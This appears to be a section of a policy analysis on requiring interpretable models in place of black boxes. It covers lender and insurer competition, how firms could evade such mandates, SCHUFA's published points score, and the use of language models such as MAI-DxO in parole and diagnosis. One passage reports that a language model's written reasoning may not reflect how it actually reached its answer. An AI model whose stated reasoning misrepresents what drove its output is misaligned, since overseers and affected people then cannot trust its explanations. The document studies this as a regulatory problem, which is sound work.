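**Permission for a black box should end once an interpretable model comes within the margin**, because the reason for granting it is then gone. A permission granted for the FICO data in 2018, for example, should have ended around 2022, when by Rudin's account small readable models caught up. Withdrawal will be easier if the deployer runs its best interpretable model alongside the black box from the start. The deployer has to build that model anyway if the statute requires a comparison. Running it on live cases shows whether the accuracy gap is shrinking, and gives the deployer something to switch to if a circuit breaker stops the black box.

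## Competitive pressure and evasion

A firm can have good commercial reasons to keep a black box that is no more accurate than an interpretable model. If the black box is more accurate, competition adds another reason, and even a firm that would prefer the interpretable model may think it would lose business by using it. Anyone drafting a mandate should expect some firms to try to evade it.

### Secrecy as a source of income

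Rudin argues that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could work out equally good predictions for themselves. She sees no clear way to make money from selling something like the three rules from Broward County, even though they predict as well as COMPAS. The vendor also loses nothing when its model is wrong, even if a mistake in a complicated score makes a prisoner serve extra years.

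Some firms with no secret to protect will still choose a black box because it is less work. Interpretable models can take more computing time and more knowledge of the field to build, and many organisations have no analysts trained to build them.

Keeping models secret can also help fund new products, as Rudin concedes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have been reliable. But BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been required to publish its model.

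Rudin's answer is to pay developers of public models a lump sum, and she expects such work to appeal to academics and charitable foundations. Public bodies could also fund it from what they already spend. For example, thirty counties that each pay $20,000 a year in licence fees could pool one year's fees and offer $600,000 for a risk score they could all use. That payment would cover building the model but not maintaining it, so the counties would also need a budget to keep testing the score as the population changes.

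### Two lenders and a more accurate model

Vendors gain from secrecy, but lenders who buy from them gain only if the model is useful. When a black box is more accurate, a lender that refuses to use it may lose business to one that does. Suppose two lenders each earn €10 million a year using points-based scores. A black box would cost a lender €2 million a year and save it €1 million in bad loans. If only one lender had a black box, it would also take €4 million of profit from its rival by finding good applicants whom the rival refuses or overcharges and leaving the rival with the bad ones.

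| Profit, € million | B keeps its points score | B uses a black box |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its points score** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 13 |
| **A uses a black box** | A 13, B 6 | A 9, B 9 |

Lender A earns €3 million more with the black box whatever lender B does, and the same is true for B. If both switch, each earns €9 million, down from €10 million when both used points scores. A promise to keep using points scores would probably not last, because each lender would gain by breaking it. A rule that binds both removes that temptation and keeps their earnings at €10 million each. The rule has to cover new lenders as well, since a single exempt competitor would bring the pressure back.

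Lenders would welcome the rule in this example only because the black box saves less than it costs. If the black box saved €4 million in bad loans, both lenders would earn €12 million after switching to it, and the rule would cost each of them €2 million. Such a rule can keep firms from falling behind their competitors, but they all still lose the black box's extra accuracy.

### What a one-sentence rule would cost a retailer

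Zhang measured this kind of loss for a durable goods retailer, using a trial of 176,961 households. Randomly chosen households received a $10-off promotion in the mail, and the outcome was how much each household in the trial spent in December 2003. Zhang used 80% of the data to find profitable rules for choosing whom to mail, and the rest to test them.

The best black box was a deep neural network trained directly to maximise profit. Zhang compared it with a three-clause rule under which the retailer would mail customers who had bought a lot at Christmas over the past two years and had not spent a lot in spring, or who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

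The sentence earned $2.80 per customer, 23 cents (7.5%) less than the network but 38 cents more than mailing everybody. A causal forest, another black box, earned about the same, at $2.78. The difference from the network stopped being statistically significant after three clauses, so a sentence of four or five clauses, still within Zhang's limit, might have cost the retailer very little.

The two rules produced similar profits but selected very different customers. Each selected about 18% of households, but only 6.3% were selected by both, so roughly two-thirds of the people who got the discount under one rule would have missed it under the other. Zhang also tried training the network first and then summarising it in a sentence, which raised the loss to 53 cents. A firm complying with a mandate should therefore build its simple rule from the data rather than from its old black box.

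The retailer might find it cheaper to break a law that required the sentence. Zhang supposes that it has 10 million customers, so complying, at 23 cents each, would cost $2.3 million a month. If the fine is $20 million and the firm sees a 10% chance of having to pay it, the expected penalty is $2 million, which is $300,000 less than the cost of complying. Complying would be cheaper if the firm thought the chance of a fine was above 11.5%.

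This calculation compares one month's loss with a single penalty. Over a year of monthly promotions, the loss would be $27.6 million, and a $20 million fine would not deter the firm even if it were certain. The annual figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every month is like December. But the fine is probably also too high, because €20 million (which Zhang treats as $20 million) is the most that the GDPR allows for a firm of this size.

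The retailer probably isn't breaking the law. Zhang assumes that the GDPR requires a firm to use a rule it can state in full, but the CJEU allowed that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. Missing a $10 discount is also unlikely to count as an effect similar to a legal one, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Offering a discount is a marketing decision, not a high-stakes one, so lenders or courts may not lose the same 7.5%.

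The method is still useful for setting fines. The gain from breaking a rule grows with every customer, while a flat fine stays the same. With a 10% chance of a $20 million fine, Zhang's retailer would gain by breaking the rule once it had about 8.7 million customers. With a 1% chance, it would need only about 870,000. The lower chance may be more realistic for smaller firms, because regulators tend to go after large companies, as Zhang says in an interview in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*.

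In the same interview, Zhang argues that black-box targeting can help consumers in competitive markets, because firms use the models' accuracy to offer better deals. A monopolist can use the same model to get as much as possible out of each customer. Strong competition makes it hard for either of the two lenders to forgo a black box voluntarily, but if Zhang is right, it also means that a mandate would deny borrowers a share of the savings. A regulator could respond by setting a smaller margin where many lenders compete than where one dominates.

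### Where rivalry is weak

Bail courts and benefits offices have no competitors. If a court uses a slightly less accurate score, defendants suffer from the extra errors, but no other court takes its best cases and leaves it with the worst. Public bodies like these can therefore choose interpretable models without waiting for others to do the same, and can require publication of the model in every contract. The commercial pressure on them comes mainly from vendors who want to keep their models secret, and a buyer can refuse those terms.

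Insurance is at the other extreme. Suppose half of all drivers cost an insurer €400 a year in claims and the other half cost €800. If the insurer uses a simple formula that can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone about €600. A rival whose black box can tell them apart offers the safer drivers €500, and they leave. The first insurer now collects €600 from drivers who cost it €800, so it must raise its prices or buy a black box of its own. If a mandate bound both insurers, everyone would go on paying €600. Safer drivers would then be subsidizing riskier ones, and a legislature should decide openly whether it wants that.

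Lending works much the same way, because applicants turned away by one lender apply to the next. Hiring probably falls in between. An employer that screens badly will lose good candidates to rivals, but it seldom learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so it has little evidence that a black box would do better. Employers may buy one anyway to get through thousands of applications quickly. Under a mandate, they could still automate that work with an interpretable model.

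### Competition between jurisdictions

Governments also worry about falling behind. In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the language around the change included "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness", according to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Banks were pleased with the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

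Raposo, by contrast, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has delayed the problem without fixing it. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is urging lenders to test their credit models for bias now because retraining one takes months.

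Other critics say the delay went too far. People scored during the delay lack the new protections, and the exemption for existing designs rewards firms that put a black box on the market before the deadline. Both criticisms can be right, because a delay can leave people unprotected without making the eventual rules easier to follow.

An interpretability mandate need not make local firms less competitive. If the rule applies to decisions about people in the EU, a foreign bank that lends there has to obey it too, so it gains no advantage over local banks in that market. European developers could still build black boxes for export. The greater risk is that foreign developers decide the European market isn't worth a separate model. This would matter most in fields like medical imaging, where the black box may be much better than anything interpretable.

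### Ways around a mandate

If a rule applies only to automated decisions, a lender can have an employee sign off on each one. An officer who handles 200 applications in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each and will mostly agree with the model. After the CJEU's judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA, its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said that demand for its scores had not fallen and that a few clients had changed their processes in response, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*. The article doesn't describe the changes, and some clients may have added a real review.

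An inspector can check how often staff overrule the model and how long they spend on each case. Requiring a minimum number of overrules would be a mistake, because staff could meet the quota by overruling the model at random. A mandate is safer if it covers any model that contributes substantially to a decision, no matter who signs the decision.

A lender can also get around a mandate by buying scores from an agency that uses a black box. "Refuse anyone who scores below 600" is a simple rule, but it doesn't explain a refusal if the agency calculates the score in secret. The SCHUFA judgment partly closes this route, because it treats the agency itself as making a decision when lenders draw strongly on its score. A mandate could go further and presume that a bought score is decisive unless the lender shows otherwise. Germany's new statute on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection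 Act, takes effect in November 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), asks whether the statute will reliably cover all external credit scores.

A single firm can also evade the requirement by feeding a neural network's output into its points score, so the definition of an interpretable model should restrict the inputs.

That restriction would not stop a firm from moving the black box to an earlier stage. A lender might use a points score for everyone who applies, but let a neural network choose who sees the advertisement or receives an invitation. The models Zhang compared were built for this kind of task, choosing whom to contact. Someone who never hears of a cheap loan has no refusal to contest, so a mandate for lending should also cover how lenders choose who receives an offer.

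### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA, the agency whose secrecy led to the 2023 judgment, has since published a points score that people can add up for themselves. It launched the score for consumers on 17 March 2026, and business customers had been able to use it since April 2025, as Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The new score uses twelve criteria in place of about 250 pieces of data. SCHUFA gives the scale as 100 to 999 points and says that consumers and companies now see the same score. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists the criteria from the agency's website:

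| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | 100 to 264 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0 to 66 |
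| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 0 to 61 |
| Mortgage | 0 to 55 |
| Identity check on record | 0 to 38 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0 to 36 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0 to 19 |

Anyone with an unresolved missed payment gets no score. Huertas gives a somewhat different list, which includes the consumer's age, but the maximum points in Jäger's list add up to 999.

The change's effect on accuracy is harder to determine. While SCHUFA was still designing the score, one of its managers, Andre Muhle, explained that newer data alone would have improved the predictions significantly. Dropping factors that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, offset that improvement, so the agency expected accuracy to stay about the same. That compares a new simple model with an old complicated one, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap, but Muhle's account implies that a complicated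 model using the newer data would have been more accurate. SCHUFA says that tests by its customers confirm the score's accuracy, but Huertas's account of this includes no figure. The agency also reported that 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class, which shows that the two scores mostly agree but not that either is accurate.

SCHUFA's scores already used logistic regression, so the reform did not replace a complicated machine-learning model. heise online reports that Birkholz ruled out complex AI because it would be harder to explain. The old scores were hard to follow because there were more than 50 of them, the factors interacted, and the agency kept the weights secret. SCHUFA calls the reform voluntary. It began the project in 2022, before the judgment, though Huertas notes that commentators think the court's rulings made more openness unavoidable.

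Openness has not visibly hurt SCHUFA's income so far. Its revenue from credit products rose 2.8% in 2025, to €252.3 million, but this is a weak test of Rudin's argument because the points table became public only in 2026. SCHUFA may also have less to lose from openness than some vendors. Lenders need its 966 million pieces of information about individuals to calculate the score, so, unlike a vendor whose only product is a formula, it can publish its formula and still have something to sell.

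Lenders have been slow to switch. Around a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had adopted the new one by March 2026. Only eight of the 100 largest customers had done so, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, which forecast 25 by the end of the year. Slow adoption is what we would expect from the example of the two lenders if the old scores were more useful, but banks also have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they change, which may explain most of the delay. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028, and in the meantime an applicant may not know which score a lender used.

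The reform also does not cover scores that SCHUFA builds for individual clients. Huertas suggests that firms consider whether they need extra data or internal models to distinguish risks as finely as before. A bank could feed the public score into a private black-box model, and an applicant who had checked all twelve criteria would still not know why the bank refused her.

Vendors often defend secrecy by arguing that people would manipulate a model they could see. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be safe to publish, because people would improve it by becoming more creditworthy. Several criteria in SCHUFA's new score don't work that way. Someone who opens three bank accounts or credit cards in a year, more than 28 days apart, loses all 117 points for that criterion, even if she is only moving to cheaper banks. Some consumers in vzbv's report feel forced to avoid such changes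 to protect their scores. The report draws on selected cases from advice centres, so it can't show how common this is.

If many people do stay with their bank, a published score could weaken competition between banks, which are also SCHUFA's main owners, according to a *Handelsblatt* article republished by BIIA, a trade association. But the complaints also show that publication is worthwhile, because customers can now object to losing points for switching banks. That was much harder when they didn't know how much switching affected their score.

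## Language models in high-stakes decisions

A language model is a large neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict and produce words. A lender that must use a points score for its tables of customer data could instead give each application to a language model as a written document. Rudin's Senate proposal would not prevent this, because it covers only tabular data. A parole board that had to use an interpretable model for a prisoner's record in a spreadsheet would likewise be free of that requirement if it kept the same record as prose.

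Rudin acknowledges that language generation benefits from very complex models. A points score cannot interview a patient, for example. Extending her rule to text would achieve little for such tasks, because it permits a black box if nobody can construct an equally accurate interpretable model. That is always true when no interpretable model can do the task at all, so even a bad language model would be allowed. An outright ban would keep bad models out, but it would also exclude excellent ones.

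### What a ban could cost in diagnosis

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors, who rank the likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check the others' work. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%. The results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026.

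That is 47 more correct diagnoses in every 100 hard cases and 33 more in every 100 emergency cases. Both figures compare the system with physicians, not with an interpretable model, so they don't measure the accuracy gap discussed so far. They are closer to a capability loss, meaning everything lost by insisting on an interpretable model, including tasks it cannot do. If a law removed the system and no interpretable model could replace it, patients would have to rely on the physicians' diagnoses.

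How much they would lose in practice depends on what the simulation measures. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the simulation. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the system then asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model, which has the whole case file, reveals only what is requested. If the file lacks a test result, the second model generates one that fits the case. A third model grades the final diagnosis against the published diagnosis, using criteria that physicians wrote.

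This is a better test than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to work out what information it needs. Memory of the published cases is also unlikely to explain the scores. The team held back the 56 newest cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on those as on the rest.

The hard cases include no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a rare disease. A system that identified 83% of them, but wrongly diagnosed a rare disease in 5% of the others, would make 8 correct diagnoses and about 50 false ones. The simulation would count the 8 correct diagnoses but leave out the 50 false ones.

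The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Access to reference works was enough to raise their score on the hard cases from 22% to 36%, and a team of specialists might have done much better. The simulations also don't show whether patients would be treated better or live longer. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

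An interpretable competitor to MAI-DxO is at least conceivable in a single speciality. Nori and colleagues recount that researchers built diagnostic systems from explicit probabilities decades ago, and that some reached expert level in kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. People can inspect such probabilities, but the systems never spread widely, partly because experts had to supply the probability of each finding under each disease. Regulating MAI-DxO doesn't require settling whether that work is now practical, but a funded contest could test this.

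Opacity also matters less in diagnosis than in parole. If the system suggests a rare infection, a doctor can often order a test to confirm it or rule it out. This is close to Rudin's exception for results that people can easily check.

### Language models that people can partly read

Researchers have tried to build language models that are interpretable by design, so that a regulator would not have to choose between a black box and no model at all. In an ordinary language model, each part is connected to a great many others, and nearly all the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part affects another, are nonzero. To simplify the network, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most weights to zero during training (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

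They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed every part the model didn't need, which left a small "circuit". One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In that circuit, one unit detects an opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later step copies the answer to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

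A circuit like this can reveal a fault before anyone has seen it cause an error, which is what an inspector of a parole model would want. The circuit that tracks nested brackets averages over the preceding text, so the researchers expected a very long list to dilute the signal and mislead the model. Long lists did mislead it, and they also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, for both training and use. The cost of use may not matter much here. If an ordinary model processes a parole file for one cent, a sparse one would do so for between one and ten euros, which is trivial beside the cost of a hearing. Training is the bigger obstacle, since a model that would normally cost €1 million to train would cost €100 million to €1 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely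 ever to match the most capable models. It also took a researcher about a day to work out each of the three circuits they studied closely, and judging a parole file is far more complicated than matching quotation marks.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. That helps researchers, but a prisoner would still need to know how thousands of weights combined to produce a refusal.

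The company Guide Labs leaves most of the network opaque and makes the last stage readable. Its model Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe, has eight billion weights and works in three stages:

1. An ordinary network reads the text and turns it into lists of numbers.
2. A "concept module" rewrites each list as a sum of known concepts, which come from a library of over 33,000 with labels in plain language, unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels, and a residual for whatever is left.
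3. The model scores every candidate word by adding up the contributions from these parts.

The breakdown is exact because the last stage is only addition. If the word "refuse" scored 4.0, a reader might see that known concepts such as debt contributed 2.1, unknown concepts 1.4 and the residual 0.5. An auditor can also suppress a concept, or blank out a word in the file, and see whether the answer changes. Blanking out words is a fair test of this model because it was trained to fill in blanks in text.

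The breakdown does not show how the first stage decided that a concept was present. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They also warn of leakage, in which a concept contains information that its label does not describe, such as a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. In a loan file, "stable employment" could similarly carry information about ethnicity, and an applicant who read the breakdown would see nothing wrong.

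In one version, the concept module accounted for about 88% of the model's output, measured by adding up the sizes of the contributions. But that figure includes unknown concepts as well as known ones, so the share people can interpret is smaller.

On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B, an ordinary model of similar size. The gap was small in school mathematics (44.4% against 48.7%) and large on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects (46.4% against 65.4%). Part of the gap probably comes from less training rather than interpretability, because the ordinary models in the comparison were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

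A cleaner test compared models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation. The module slightly changed the exponent in the formula that relates error to computation, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the loss in performance from interpretability does not grow with scale. That conclusion needs some care, because the effect of even a fixed difference in exponents compounds as computation increases. A difference of 0.001 shifts the ratio between the two models' errors by only about 0.7% with every thousandfold increase in computation, but a larger difference would matter for the biggest models.

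The unlabelled parts help limit the loss of accuracy. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, explains that a model restricted to labelled concepts often loses accuracy because it discards information the labels don't capture. Newer designs recover accuracy by adding an unlabelled channel, which lets information through a part of the model that people cannot read. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore remains, but within a single model. Neither Steerling-8B nor the sparse models would count as interpretable under a statute that requires people to be able to follow a decision from the facts to the result, but they could still make an audit more informative.

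### Why written reasoning is not enough

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and MAI-DxO generates a written debate among five simulated doctors. This text can influence the answer, since the model takes in its own earlier words, but ordinary training does not require it to cover everything that affected the result. It therefore has the same weakness as a post-hoc explanation, even though the model writes it first, and a parole board could easily mistake it for the reasons behind the answer. Madsen and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that plausible written reasoning need not reflect how a model reached its answer.

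Suppose a parole board gives a language model the same prisoner's file twice, changing only the home address. The model recommends release the first time and refusal the second, citing "limited progress in treatment" as the reason for refusal. That reason may be true, but nothing in the text would show that the address changed the recommendation. The prisoner has only one version, so he can't compare the two.

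A mandate should therefore not accept a language model's written reasoning in place of an interpretable model. The reasoning is still useful where it makes claims that someone can look up, such as "he missed three appointments in March". A possible compromise is to use the language model only for such claims.

### A language model reads and a points score decides

In this design, a language model reads the file and fills in a short form, and a published points score turns the form into a recommendation. Suppose a parole score gives one point for each previous conviction and one for each disciplinary offence in the past year, and subtracts two for completing a treatment programme. The board's policy is to recommend release at four points or fewer. A prisoner with three convictions and two recent disciplinary offences has completed the programme, so his correct total is three.

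| What the language model does | Total | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Counts an acquittal as a conviction | 4, release | The prisoner, who can also see that it made no difference |
| Misses the certificate from the treatment programme | 5, refuse | The prisoner |
| Treats an argument with a guard as an offence | 4, release | The prisoner sees the extra offence, but not why the model counted it |
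| Overlooks a conviction | 2, release | Someone who checks the file, though the prisoner has no reason to complain |
| Counts arguments as offences more often for one ethnic group | Varies | Only an auditor who compares many files |

If the language model had made the recommendation by itself, all five errors would have been hard to find. With the form, the prisoner can correct the plain mistakes as long as each entry shows the passage it came from. For the errors in the last two rows, staff should check a random sample of forms against the files, including those of released prisoners, and an auditor should test whether the model treats similar incidents the same way for different groups.

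A field such as "remorse" would bring back the black box, because the score would treat the language model's overall judgment of the prisoner as a fact. The form should contain only facts that a passage in the file can prove or disprove. It should also record plain answers instead of probabilities, because an entry such as "73% likely to have completed treatment" could allow the kind of leakage found in concept models. For the same reason, developers should not train the language model on parole outcomes, because that would reward it for encoding predictive hints in the form.

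The design can lose accuracy in two places:

loss = (accuracy of the best model with the whole file − accuracy of the best model with the form) + (accuracy of the best model with the form − accuracy of the points score)

The second bracket is the familiar, usually small gap on tabular data. The first depends on how much useful information the file contains that the form cannot record, and could be close to zero or large. The seizure score 2HELPS2B shows why the two need separate tests. Neurologists read the brain recordings, and a points score converts their readings into a seizure risk. Rudin told the Senate that it is as accurate as any black box anyone could construct "from this patient data". If she meant the neurologists' readings, her claim covers only the second bracket, and a network that worked from the raw recordings might find useful information that the readings miss.

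The diagnosis simulation also gives some evidence of how well language models report facts from a file. Physicians reviewed 508 answers from the model that held the case files and flagged eight (1.6%) as possibly inappropriate. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.1%. This is encouraging but only loosely relevant to parole, because the reviewers were looking mainly for answers that gave too much away, some of the answers were invented on purpose, and a published case report is much tidier than a prison file. A test for parole would have staff fill in the same forms by hand, resolve the disagreements, and report the error rate for every field.

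Small error rates add up across a form, as they do with typing errors. If the model gets each field right 98% of the time, about 17% of forms with nine fields will contain a mistake (1 − 0.98⁹). Suppose one mistaken form in ten leads to a different recommendation. In 100,000 cases, factual errors would then change about 1,660 recommendations. If the points score is normally right 71.5% of the time, and the mistakes fall evenly, about 1,190 of those recommendations change from right to wrong and about 470 change from wrong to right by luck, so measured accuracy falls by only 0.7 points. A regulator should therefore set a separate limit on factual errors, because the fall in accuracy reflects fewer than half of the changed recommendations.

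### How to reword the rule

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot compare it with an interpretable one for every possible use, so a mandate has to apply to the decision. It could cover anyone who uses a model to make, or substantially contribute to, a decision on parole, bail or a home loan. It would apply to data in any form, including spreadsheets and written files. The duty would fall on the parole board or the lender, who could still use the same language model to draft letters. The mandate would also cover an official who pastes a file into a chatbot and asks what to do.

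For these decisions, the rule can then treat reading the files and making the prediction separately. A language model may supply a fact if the form shows the supporting passage and the person concerned has a chance to correct the fact. An interpretable model must combine the facts into a prediction. A deployer that wants the language model to do both should have to show that the language model beats the two-part design by more than the margin on the same files. This restores the comparison that Rudin's rule requires, because an interpretable model can make the prediction once the language model has read the files.

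Separating the components doesn't work for open-ended diagnosis, where choosing the next question is most of the task. The rule there has to rest on evidence of performance, so the deployer may use the black box only after a trial on ordinary patients, including healthy ones, shows that it leads to better decisions than existing practice. MAI-DxO has not yet met that standard because its published results come from simulations.

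Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. It makes sense for a regulator to compare a system with whoever would otherwise do the work. That may be one generalist in a remote clinic and a team of specialists in a large hospital, so the same system could deserve approval in the clinic but not in the hospital.

The evidence must also come from the version in use. With the same simple instructions, one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, solved 49.3% of the journal cases and another, o3, solved 78.6%, so a trial of a diagnostic system is weak evidence about its performance once the vendor has replaced the model inside it. Approval should apply to a specific model and lapse when that model changes. But if every new version needed a full trial before use, patients could be stuck with an inferior one for years. A regulator could avoid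 most of that delay by keeping a secret set of test cases, including healthy patients, and allowing a new model to be used during its trial if it does at least as well on them as the old one.
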